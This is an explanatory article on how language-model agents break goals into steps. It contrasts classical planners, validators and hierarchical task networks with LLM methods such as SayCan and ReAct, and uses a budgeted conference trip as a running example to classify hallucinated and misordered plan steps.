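# Hallucination and missing execution guarantees when language models break tasks into steps for agents

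## What are task decomposition and an execution guarantee?

Task decomposition means splitting a goal into smaller steps, with an order or dependencies among them, as people do when they write a to-do list. Computer scientists have studied it for decades as part of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In recent years large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, have taken over much of this work in software that books, buys and edits on a user's behalf. An LLM can turn a goal stated in ordinary language into a plausible list of steps within seconds, but nothing in the method ensures that the steps exist, that anyone could perform them in that order, or that they reach the goal. The method also doesn't ensure that a run that stops halfway leaves things in a known state.

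Software of this kind is called an agent. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the developer Willison (2025) defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program the model can call, such as a flight search or a payment form. The model only produces text, so it writes a request for a tool. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, so the next request can depend on it. The loop ends at a stopping condition, such as when the model's output indicates that the goal has been reached.

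"Get me to the conference" is too large for one such request, so the model has to break it into a sequence of steps, called the plan. Some agents write the whole plan before acting, and others choose each step after seeing the last result. Steps can also vary in size. "Book a hotel" might be a single call to a reservation service or a dozen clicks on a website. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers decomposition in both text and robots, finds no depth of decomposition that suits every task. With robots, goals that are too coarse overwhelm the low-level controllers, while goals that are too fine add coordination work.

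### States, actions and valid plans

*Introduction to AI Planning*, a set of lecture notes by Aiello and Georgievski (2024), dates the start of automated planning to around 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The field's basic terms are still in use. A state is a description of all the relevant facts at one moment, and an action turns one state into another. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. In the notes' example, a person is inside a locked home without keys and wants to be outside with them. The plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave. The person cannot open the door first, because having the keys is a precondition of that action.

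Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the definition in compact form. A planning task is a tuple

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

in which S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The function γ is the transition model. It takes a state and an action and gives the next state, and for some pairs it has no value, which means that the action is not applicable there. A plan ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩ is executable if every action aₜ is applicable in the state sₜ₋₁ that the earlier actions have produced, where sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). It is valid if, in addition, the final state s_T belongs to G. A task is solvable if it has at least one valid plan.

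For large problems, γ is too big to write out as a table. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible "load" actions for a haulage firm with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. People therefore describe each kind of action once, by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes, and a program computes the next state as s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

### A conference trip

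Suppose that an agent must arrange a conference trip for a traveller who has €900. The traveller needs a flight, a hotel room for three nights and a taxi from the airport to the hotel. Three actions will do:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Book flight (€420) | A seat is free; the traveller has no ticket; at least €420 remains | The traveller has a ticket; the money falls by €420 |
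| Book hotel (€360) | A room is free; the traveller has no room; at least €360 remains | The traveller has a room; the money falls by €360 |
| Book taxi (€40) | The traveller has a ticket and a room (the taxi firm wants a flight number and an address) but no taxi; at least €40 remains | The traveller has a taxi; the money falls by €40 |

At the start, a seat and a room are available, and the traveller has booked nothing. The goal is to have a ticket, a room and a taxi.

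The plan "book flight, book hotel, book taxi" is valid. Each action's preconditions hold when it is taken, and the money falls from €900 to €480, €120 and finally €80. The plan "book flight, book taxi, book hotel" contains the same three steps but fails at step 2, because the traveller has no room yet and so no address to give. Booking the taxi at that point is an inapplicable step, which differs from a hallucinated step, one that relies on a tool or fact that does not exist. Of the six possible orders, only the two that put the taxi last are valid. A plan that books only the flight and the hotel is executable but not valid, because it never reaches the goal.

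A plan can fail at a later step than the one that contained the mistake. If the agent picks a €600 fare, the flight booking succeeds, but the remaining €300 is too little for the hotel, so the plan fails there.

Real versions of the task are longer. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for agents, includes a conference trip task with transport, a hotel and a budget. The reference solution takes 11 to 13 tool calls because the agent also has to check its bookings, add up its spending and send an itinerary.

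### Sound and complete planners, PDDL and validators

A planner is a program that takes a planning task and looks for a plan. It is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that always answers "no plan" is sound but not complete. Forward search, the simplest method, starts from s₀ and tries the applicable actions one after another, backing up when it gets stuck. It is sound because it adds only applicable actions and stops only in a goal state. It is complete because the number of states is finite and the search eventually covers them. However, a complete planner may take too long to be practical, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

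LLM planning guarantees neither property. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) make this point in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, although they also found that the strongest model solved more tasks modelled on a recent planning competition than the competition's winning planners did. A success rate measures how often a planner was right on a sample of tasks, whereas soundness covers every plan the planner will ever return. The difference is clearest when no plan exists. If the traveller's budget is cut to €700, the flight and hotel, at €780 together, exceed it. A sound planner cannot return a plan for that trip, but an LLM can, as Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025) observe in *ChatHTN* about problems that lack some key resource.

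For a program to check any of this, someone has to write the transition model down. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold among them and the available actions; the task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In PDDL the taxi booking might look like this:

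```
(:action book-taxi
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (have-ticket) (have-room)
                     (not (have-taxi)) (>= (money-left) 40))
  :effect (and (have-taxi) (decrease (money-left) 40)))
```

A validator is a program that runs a plan against such a model and reports the first step that fails. The usual one is VAL. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes it as a tool first built to check several thousand plans from competitors in a planning contest. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes its two checks. VAL tests each action's preconditions in order and, if they all pass, compares the final state with the goal. Given the plan that books the taxi second, it stops at the taxi. Checking a plan this way is far easier than finding one because it takes a single pass and no search.

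Howey and colleagues also wanted VAL to help people fix their plans. A long precondition can fail because of one small fact. In their example, a factory machine will not start processing because nobody has switched it on. VAL can therefore list what must become true for the failed action to go ahead (in the travel example, "the traveller has a room"), but it does not identify which action should make it true. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL simply to discard every invalid plan that their LLMs produced.

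### Decompositions written by hand

Classical planners search among single actions. Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) are the older formal counterpart to what LLM agents do, because they make the decomposition explicit. People write the permitted decompositions by hand. The lecture slides *HTN Representation and Planning* (Nau, 2025) introduce the idea with a travel example. A brute-force search for a way to a distant city must consider many combinations of vehicles and routes, while an experienced traveller has a few recipes, such as buying a ticket, getting to the local airport, flying, and travelling on from the far airport.

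An HTN planner uses two main kinds of task. A primitive task is an ordinary action, such as booking the taxi. A compound task, such as "arrange the trip", specifies what to accomplish but not how. For each compound task, people supply one or more methods. A method lists the subtasks that may replace the task, the conditions under which the replacement is allowed, and any constraints on order. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes how the planner picks a compound task, applies a method, and repeats until only primitive tasks remain. The order can be partial; *HDDL* (2019), which defines a language for such problems, treats a task network as a partially ordered set of tasks. A method for "arrange the trip" would list the three bookings, require the flight and the hotel to come before the taxi, and leave the order of those two open, so it could never produce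 the plan that books the taxi second.

This protection applies only to situations the methods cover. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, one of the most stringent requirements of HTN planning is that people must provide a method for every task in every situation where it can be decomposed. If the airport closes and nobody has written a method for taking the train, the planner returns no plan, even if the train would be an obvious choice to a person.

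ChatHTN, a system by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, asks ChatGPT to decompose a compound task when it has no usable method for it. It then inserts a verifier task, an action that changes nothing and has the compound task's intended results as its preconditions. If those results are missing, the verifier is not applicable and the planner abandons that branch. ChatHTN is therefore sound, though not complete. The researchers were surprised to find that ChatGPT's decompositions could interact badly even with hand-written methods that were correct on their own, so they placed a verifier after every decomposition, including the hand-written ones.

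An ordinary LLM agent has no hand-written methods. The model writes a new decomposition for each goal, which lets the agent accept almost any goal. Usually nobody has written a transition model either. The prompt describes the current state in prose, and the model has to simulate later states implicitly (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, 2025). According to *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026), one earlier LLM planner offers no guarantee that its plans are correct or that preconditions hold, because it lacks a formal encoding of constraints and state transitions, and part of the effort shifts to resource-intensive handling of failures during the run.

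### Plan guarantees and execution guarantees

Two guarantees can be missing when an agent arranges the trip. A plan guarantee is an assurance, before the agent acts, that a plan is valid under a stated transition model. It can come from a sound planner or from a sound validator that passes the plan. An execution guarantee is an assurance about what happens while the steps run, for example that each step takes effect exactly once, or that a failed run ends with its earlier steps reversed.

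A guarantee about a plan is only as reliable as the model the plan is based on. Howey and colleagues note that even a proof that a planner is sound depends on how the proof's writer formulated the meaning of the planning notation. Classical planning also assumes that the planner knows the full state, that each action has one certain outcome, and that only the planned actions change the world, assumptions that can all fail on a booking website.

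Suppose a validator has passed the plan "book flight, book hotel, book taxi". The flight booking succeeds and €480 remains. If the city charges a visitor tax of €45 a night that the model omits, the hotel costs €495 and the plan fails. The plan can also fail when the model is accurate, if another guest takes the last room while the agent is paying for the flight. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) treats outside events and the actions of other agents as standard hazards that can break the preconditions of a running plan. In both cases the validator worked correctly, but the traveller has a €420 ticket and no hotel room.

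A lost reply is harder to deal with. If the connection times out after the agent requests a ticket, the agent gets an error, but the airline's server may have sold the ticket anyway. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that the agent can then be wrong about what happened even though it and the tool both worked correctly. *AGIBenchmark* includes this case in its conference trip. In one condition, the first outbound booking returns a message that the request has gone to the operator and the result is not yet confirmed. The wording is the same whether or not a ticket exists, so booking again could buy a second ticket, while finishing without checking could leave the traveller with none. For the traveller with €900, a second ticket would leave €60, which is too little for the hotel. The agent can find out whether the ticket exists by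 calling a tool that lists its bookings.

A system can also have an execution guarantee without a plan guarantee. *Atomix* (2026) describes a runtime, a layer of software between an agent and its tools, that lets each tool run when the agent calls it but makes the effects permanent only when a whole group of steps is ready to settle. In its example, a holiday-booking agent's flight step fails, so the runtime should abort everything. How much it can undo depends on the step. The flight hold is refundable and the hotel can be cancelled for a fee, but the confirmation email can't be unsent. *SagaLLM* (2025) similarly pairs each booking in a trip with a compensating action that reverses it.

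If such a runtime executes the plan that books the taxi second, the flight hold goes through, the taxi firm refuses the request because it has no address, and the runtime releases the hold. The traveller still has the €900 but has no trip. If the runtime executes the plan that stops after the hotel, both bookings settle exactly once, but there is no taxi at the airport. In both cases the runtime has done everything it guarantees, because it doesn't guarantee that the plan is good.

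Some recent systems try to supply both assurances. *Soteria* (2026) combines formal verification of the plan in advance with enforcement at run time. In one trace of a cancellation plan, the model tried to skip a required check. The run-time guard blocked the call and returned a list of the actions available at that point, and the model corrected the error in its next steps. By contrast, if a tool runs and its result violates the effects promised in its description, Soteria aborts the run, because the advance verification relied on that description.

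## How does a language model break a goal into steps?

An LLM writes a plan the way it writes any other text, by continuing a prompt. The prompt contains the goal, usually a description of the available actions, and sometimes a worked example, and the model continues it with a list of steps. Agents differ mainly in how many steps the model writes before the first one runs, and in what the surrounding program does with a step before running it.

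### From free text to permitted actions

In early 2022, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues found in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* that LLMs could break a goal into steps without being trained to do so. They gave GPT-3 one household task with its steps, then the name of another, such as "make breakfast", and let it continue. Human judges rated the largest model's plans correct 78% of the time, compared with 70% for plans by people, though those people had worked with a restrictive graphical interface. However, only about 8% of the model's plans could run in VirtualHome, a simulated home where actions have a fixed form and preconditions. The simulator had no action for "microwave the chocolate milk", and "open TV" should have been "switch on TV". A plan also failed if it took milk from the fridge without opening the fridge first.

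Their remedy was to list all 47,522 steps that the simulator permitted and to replace each step the model wrote with the nearest one in meaning. A second language model, f, turns every phrase into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close the phrases are. For candidate phrases â from the planning model, the program picks the permitted action a that maximises

cos(f(â), f(a)) + β · P(â)

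where P(â) is the average log-probability that the planning model gave to the words of the phrase, and β is a weight. The permitted action then goes into the prompt in place of the original phrase, so the model writes its next step as a continuation of steps that exist.

With this procedure and an example task chosen to resemble the new one, the share of GPT-3's plans that could run rose from 8% to 73%, but the plans' judged correctness fell from 78% to 66%. Some steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", had no single counterpart in the simulator, and some plans ended early because nothing on the list was close enough. The procedure also ignores the state of the home. It can still put "grab milk" before "open fridge", since both are on the list.

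SayCan, a robot system from Google, added an estimate of what was possible at the moment. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, started from the observation that an LLM asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that has none. SayCan therefore doesn't let the model write freely. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The LLM scores each description as a possible next step, and a separate function, trained by reinforcement learning on attempts at the skills, estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the current state. The system picks the skill with the highest product:

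π* = argmax p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i), over all π in Π

Here Π is the set of skills, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, i is the instruction, s is the current state, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. The product is based on the assumption that a skill that succeeds helps with the probability the LLM gave it, and that a skill that fails doesn't help at all. After the robot tries the skill, the system adds the skill's description to the prompt and scores every skill again, until "done" gets the highest score.

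Suppose that someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the first round might look like this:

| Skill | LLM's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The LLM's score alone would select picking up a sponge that the robot can't see. Multiplying that score by the step's chance of success selects "find a sponge" instead. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85. If the LLM now scores that step at 0.60, its product is 0.51, the highest of the options, and it is selected.

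On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, against 67% when the system used the LLM's score alone. The success estimate partly replaces preconditions, but it is a learned probability about one skill at one moment, so it doesn't test whether the whole sequence reaches the goal. On the longest tasks, most failures came from the LLM stopping too soon, for example after bringing one object of two. The system also had no reliable way to detect that a skill had failed, because it added the skill's description to the prompt whether or not the skill succeeded.

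### Interleaved decomposition

Interleaved decomposition puts the result of each step into the prompt before the model writes the next one. The best-known version is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting" (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, a sentence or two about what to do next, and then an action. The program runs the action and adds the result to the prompt as an observation. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

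For the conference trip, the model's first thought might be that the flight comes first because the taxi firm wants a flight number. The action is a flight search, and the observation lists fares of €420 and €600. In its next thought, the model can compare those fares with the price of the hotel. It could not have known either fare when it received the goal.

In ReAct, Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. A thought is a text from L that is added to what the model continues from, without changing the outside world or producing an observation. In their question-answering experiments, the actions in A were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a phrase on it, and finishing with an answer. In a sample of wrong answers they read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without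 tools and none with ReAct.

It is less clear how much the thoughts themselves contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's success on tasks such as simulated housework to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, rather than to the thoughts. Even using synonyms in the examples could disrupt the method's performance. That result concerns older models and the benefit of written reasoning. It doesn't much weaken the case for observations, since an agent can't find out today's fares by reasoning alone.

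### Plan-first decomposition

In its simplest form, plan-first decomposition asks for all the steps at once by changing the wording of the prompt. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier technique, adding "Let's think step by step" to a problem so that the model writes out its reasoning. GPT-3 prompted this way left out a necessary step in 12 of 100 arithmetic problems. The paper replaced that phrase with instructions to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% with extra instructions to extract the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results. The model wrote the plan and its execution as one continuous text, without tools, so a step could be wrong but couldn't fail because of outside conditions, such as a sold-out hotel.

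*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, hands the finished plan to a program. It uses ChatGPT to coordinate specialised AI models from Hugging Face, a public collection. For a request such as finding a person's pose in a photograph and drawing somebody else in the same pose, ChatGPT first lists the subtasks, then picks a model for each from written descriptions. The program runs the models, and ChatGPT turns their results into an answer.

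Each subtask on the list has a name, a number, a "dep" field with the numbers of the subtasks it depends on, and a set of inputs. HuggingGPT had no booking tools, but in its format the conference trip would look roughly like this:

```
[{"task": "book-flight", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
  "args": {"budget": 420}},
 {"task": "book-hotel", "id": 1, "dep": [-1],
  "args": {"nights": 3}},
 {"task": "book-taxi", "id": 2, "dep": [0, 1],
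  "args": {"flight": "output of 0", "address": "output of 1"}}]
```

A "dep" of −1 means that a subtask doesn't depend on any other, so the program can book the flight and hotel in parallel, wait for both, and copy the flight number and address into the taxi request. A hand-written HTN method would express the same partial order, but here the model has written it for this one request. If the model also writes −1 for the taxi, the program starts all three subtasks at once, and the taxi firm refuses the request because it lacks the flight number and address. HuggingGPT's prompt lists the permitted types of subtask and asks for a logical order, but Shen and colleagues warn that they "cannot ensure that the generated plan will always be feasible and optimal".

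### Orchestrators and workers

On larger jobs, one model often writes the subtasks and others carry them out. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* calls this pattern orchestrator-workers. The orchestrator, the model that writes the subtasks, also combines the workers' results. It has to work out the subtasks from each request because the developer doesn't fix them in advance. For example, a change to a program may affect several files, and the request determines how many files need editing and what each edit should be. Anthropic's sample code, *Orchestrator workers* (2024), applies the pattern to jobs that need several perspectives when nobody can predict which ones will be useful.

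A worker can run its own ReAct loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar mixture as a recommended pattern, with a high-level plan and ReAct inside each step. Such systems often don't enforce the plan. In the planner-executor design that *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines, the executor receives the plan but is not forced to follow it.

Delegation also makes it harder to get the details right. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues point out in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* that nobody can settle the details of an abstract step in isolation, because the best choice depends on what comes later. A worker given only the instruction "book a flight" may choose a €600 fare and leave too little money for the hotel. Their travel system, which uses a formal planner as the orchestrator, therefore gives the booking agent information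 about how its step connects to the rest of the plan.

### Recovering from an early mistake

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write the difference between the two methods compactly. Let q be the request, a an action, o an observation and π the model. An interleaved agent draws each action from everything so far:

aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

A plan-first agent draws the whole plan from the request alone:

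(a₁, …, a_T) ~ π(q)

If the first action fails, an interleaved agent has the error message in its input when it writes the second. *Prefix Executability* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In one test, an interleaved agent using the model Llama 4 Maverick was also given a plan and attempted 200 tool-use tasks. It completed 148, but it avoided invalid steps in only 10, so 93% of its successes came after an invalid step. In one case, a tool rejected an attempt to delete a contact, and the agent recovered by first looking up the contact's identifier.

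Interleaving can also fail. Yao and colleagues saw ReAct get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures they examined, and the model had trouble recovering from them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* that the model can drift from the original goal during a long run. Writing the subtasks at the start ties them more closely to that goal, but without a way to adjust them, one error can make the whole plan fail.

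That last weakness may come more from how people have built plan-first agents than from planning ahead. Otani and colleagues noticed that many earlier comparisons didn't let these agents replan, so they let theirs write a new plan whenever a tool returned no valid result. When it replans, the agent has the same history to work from as an interleaved agent. On about 3,000 questions that required searches of databases or Wikipedia, they found no statistical evidence that interleaved agents were more accurate, and those agents used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that users usually pay for.

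This result may not apply to a booking agent. The tools in those experiments only looked things up, so a failed attempt used little time and text. The agent also replanned only after a visible failure. A €600 ticket is a valid result, so under that rule the agent would continue to the hotel. An interleaved agent would at least have the price in its context before the next step, but it might not act on it, and neither method would recover the money already spent.

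Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and conclude that whether to commit to a plan early depends mostly on how predictable the environment is. Committing early keeps a plan coherent but leaves it vulnerable to unforeseen events, and the field has moved towards interleaving and search as tasks have become more open-ended. Chen, Wang and Qu add that the role of predictability has not yet been cleanly tested.

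### What the flexibility consists of

A classical planner can't start until someone has written the whole problem in a notation such as PDDL. Huang, Liu and colleagues note that this translation from ordinary language may need experts, and that a few errors in it can make the planner fail. Earlier attempts to plan with web services, for example, generally relied on carefully crafted PDDL models that matched each service's interface exactly, according to Daneshi and colleagues.

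An LLM agent can start from a list of tools and a single sentence, even a vague one. When a person told SayCan's robot that they had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack to recover, it brought water and an apple. In PDDL, someone would have had to specify beforehand which objects are suitable after exercise. *LASP* (2024), a survey of planning with LLMs, lists ambiguous goals and poorly defined state changes among the difficulties of realistic tasks.

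The model can also fill in what the request leaves out. For example, Daneshi and colleagues say an LLM can infer a flight's time and carrier from the context and from information it already has about the user. In their system, a single agent books flights, taxis and hotels, and only the text it receives changes. They also expect such agents to work fairly well when a service changes its interface.

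New skills are easy to add to a system's planning, but not always to its execution. Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to their system, SayCan, by supplying descriptions of the skills, matching success estimates and one example in the prompt. SayCan then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

When a language model fills in details that a goal leaves out, it is guessing. If a traveller doesn't name a departure airport, a PDDL task that depends on one remains incomplete until somebody supplies it. An LLM may instead choose a plausible airport, and the plan will look finished.

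### Where the guarantee is lost

Huang, Liu and colleagues write decomposition by an LLM as

g₀, g₁, …, gₙ = decompose(E, g; Θ, P)

where E is the environment, g the goal, Θ the model's parameters and P the prompt. The transition model γ does not appear. When the LLM writes "book taxi", no program works out the state that the earlier steps would produce and checks the taxi's preconditions against it.

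If the prompt states that the taxi firm needs a flight number and an address, a capable model will usually put the taxi booking last. But the statement only makes that order more likely, whereas forward search can't add an action to the plan unless its preconditions are met. For this reason, *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) calls methods that ask an LLM for a whole plan at once "unsound and incomplete by their very nature". This description still applies to better models, although they will write fewer bad plans.

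Huang, Abbeel and colleagues restricted the model to a list of permitted actions, which ensures that each step names something the system can attempt, but not that the step will be possible when the agent reaches it. ReAct doesn't check for this either. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that ReAct adds a control loop without a formal representation of the problem, and that the record of the current state is scattered through the agent's notes and observations.

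An interleaved agent instead gets feedback from its environment. Anthropic's guide calls it crucial for agents to gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, for example from the result of a tool call. This feedback comes after the action. If the taxi firm rejects a request without an address, the agent has lost nothing and can book the hotel first. But if an airline accepts a booking for the wrong day, the traveller already owns the ticket by the time the agent finds out, if it ever does.

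## What kinds of hallucinated steps appear in plans?

Some faults in a plan are obvious as soon as the agent acts, and others are not. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error. If it books a flight from the wrong city, it gets a ticket. In the €900 conference trip, eight kinds of fault might look like this:

| Fault | Example from the trip | What could catch it before the agent acts |
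|---|---|---|
| Invented tool or object | The plan calls "book-shuttle", but the agent has no such tool | Looking the name up in the list of tools |
| Assumed fact | The plan relies on a free hotel shuttle that no search result mentioned | Comparing the plan with what the agent has read |
| Made-up argument | The agent requests a flight from Madrid, though the traveller never named a departure city | Comparing the call with the request, or asking the traveller |
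| Omitted step | The plan books the flight and the hotel but no taxi | Comparing the final state with the goal |
| Redundant step | The plan searches for hotels again after booking one | Testing whether the plan works without the step |
| Steps in the wrong order | The plan books the taxi before the hotel | Running the plan against a transition model |
| Subgoal that does not serve the goal | The plan sets out to list museums near the hotel | Testing whether the plan works without the subgoal |
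| Inapplicable step | After a €600 fare, the plan books a €360 hotel with the remaining €300 | Running the plan against a transition model |

The categories overlap. Booking the taxi second is an ordering error that also makes the booking inapplicable. An agent that assumes there is a free shuttle will probably also leave out the taxi, so one mistake produces both an assumed fact and an omitted step.

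### Faults by stage

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey, sort faults by the stage at which they arise. In their account, an agent keeps a belief state b, its current picture of the environment. It infers the user's intention I from the goal g, splits that intention into smaller ones, and turns each of these into a concrete plan p:

I = Understand(b₀, g)

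I₀, …, Iₙ = Decompose(b₀, I)

pₜ = Plan(bₜ, Iₜ)

An agent can go wrong at the first stage by misunderstanding the request. If it takes "Get me to the conference" as a request to register for the livestream, the traveller won't get there even if every later step is correct. Lin and colleagues list omitted, redundant and disordered subtasks as errors in decomposition. In the last stage, an agent may misread how objects relate to one another, for example by planning a ten-minute taxi ride from an airport that is an hour away.

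Lin and colleagues class invented tools and made-up arguments separately, as execution faults, and have further groups for perception, memory and communication between agents. Planning and execution are easy to tell apart in a plan-first agent, but an interleaved agent writes each step and the call that performs it almost together, so it is hard to say whether an invented tool is a planning fault or an execution fault.

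### What counts as a hallucination

Lin and colleagues call all of these faults hallucinations. Their definition covers "fictitious or erroneous operations" that an overconfident agent produces, so it includes booking the taxi too early, even though the taxi firm, the hotel and the tools all exist.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use an even broader definition for their field, the response to cyberattacks. An action aₜ is hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected time T that remains until the task is complete, assuming the best possible choices afterwards:

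E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁]

Their examples include patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist and shutting down a component that exists but has nothing to do with the attack. By this standard, the list of museums is also a hallucination.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) uses the term "hallucination" more narrowly, starting from a textbook definition of it as a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world. For code, those facts are the existing software libraries, their interfaces and whatever the user has supplied. An invented function is therefore a hallucination, but a syntax error is not, because it breaks a rule of the language and makes no false claim about the world.

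In what follows, a hallucinated step is one that relies on a tool, object, fact or result that doesn't exist or that the agent never observed. Other faults are planning errors, which we separate because they need different remedies. There is a case for the broad usage, which calls both hallucinations, since a traveller ends up without a hotel room whether the agent invented a hotel or forgot to book one.

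A look-up catches an invented tool, and a validator catches a taxi booked too early, but both can miss an assumed fact. If an LLM writes the PDDL starting state and includes a free shuttle that it has only assumed exists, the validator VAL will pass a plan that depends on the shuttle.

It is sometimes hard to tell a hallucinated step from one that is in the wrong order. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, uses "hallucinated tool use" for any call whose preconditions fail. In one of its examples, an agent tries to run a script called reproduce.py in a folder that doesn't contain it. The step is hallucinated if the agent assumed that the project came with the script, but out of order if the agent had meant to write the script first. A program that checks for the file can't distinguish the two cases because the file is missing in both.

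Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 runs from a public set of 80,036 that Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* introduced in 2024. They confirmed 9,595 faulty calls among about 120,800, and 44% of the runs had at least one. Most of the faults concerned something that wasn't there:

| What the call got wrong | Share of faulty calls |
|---|---|
| A file, folder or path | 43.3% |
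| A Python package or import | 24.5% |
| A function or other name in the code | 17.5% |
| The format of a tool's arguments | 12.7% |
| The state of the editor, such as which file was open | 2.0% |

Only the last row mainly covers steps that were inapplicable in the narrow sense. A newer model, Qwen3.8, had such faults in 79 of 475 runs. That count comes from an automatic checker that missed over a quarter of the faults in an earlier test, so the two rates aren't comparable.

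When Shan and colleagues used the same checker to warn agents which item was missing, the agents repaired 95 of 100 faulty calls. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced the missing name with a similar one that didn't exist either. On the 79 Qwen3.8 runs, blocking faulty calls in advance cut the agents' running time by 16%, but the agents solved 48 tasks with or without the checker. They probably recovered from most of these errors without it, since a missing file produces a clear error message.

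### Finding the step responsible

It is harder to find the fault when a run ends with a plausible but wrong answer. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this problem, contains 693 runs, or trajectories, from seven agent frameworks, 443 of them with a wrong result. It sorts the wrong ones into five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use) with 14 subcategories. It uses the word "hallucination" broadly. Of the 103 tool-use cases, 32 are missing calls and 23 are unnecessary ones, and an agent can make either error without inventing anything.

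The benchmark defines the responsible step by asking what would have happened if the agent had got that step right. Let τ be the run, y(τ) its answer and y* the correct answer. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from correcting step t and then redoing the later steps. The responsible step is

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

Suppose the agent misreads the conference dates at step 1, books a flight for the wrong day at step 2 and reserves the wrong hotel nights at step 3. Correcting only the flight would leave the hotel booking wrong, because the agent would still take its dates from step 1. Correcting step 1 would fix both bookings, so step 1 is responsible. If correcting either of two steps would be enough, the earlier one is responsible under the definition.

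Ten annotators applied the definition by tracing each error to its source, using LLM-drafted reference solutions. Their initial agreement on the responsible step was 78%, and they resolved disagreements through discussion.

Liu and colleagues then gave 13 models the complete runs. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located the responsible step in 41.1% of the wrong runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 42.7%, when it received the run one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens.

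In the paper, five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on tool-use faults, with scores ranging from 3.9% to 19.4%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these faults are hard to locate because the model has to work out the state of the environment from the record. A missing call may be especially hard to locate because the record contains no faulty line.

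These counts don't measure how common each fault is, because Liu and colleagues balanced the categories on purpose. They also removed runs that ended without an answer, runs with only one or two steps, and runs on which four LLM judges fully agreed. Two of those judges were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the benchmark leaves out many cases these models found easy. Both models would probably do better on ordinary runs, and newer models may do better still.

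### Invented software packages

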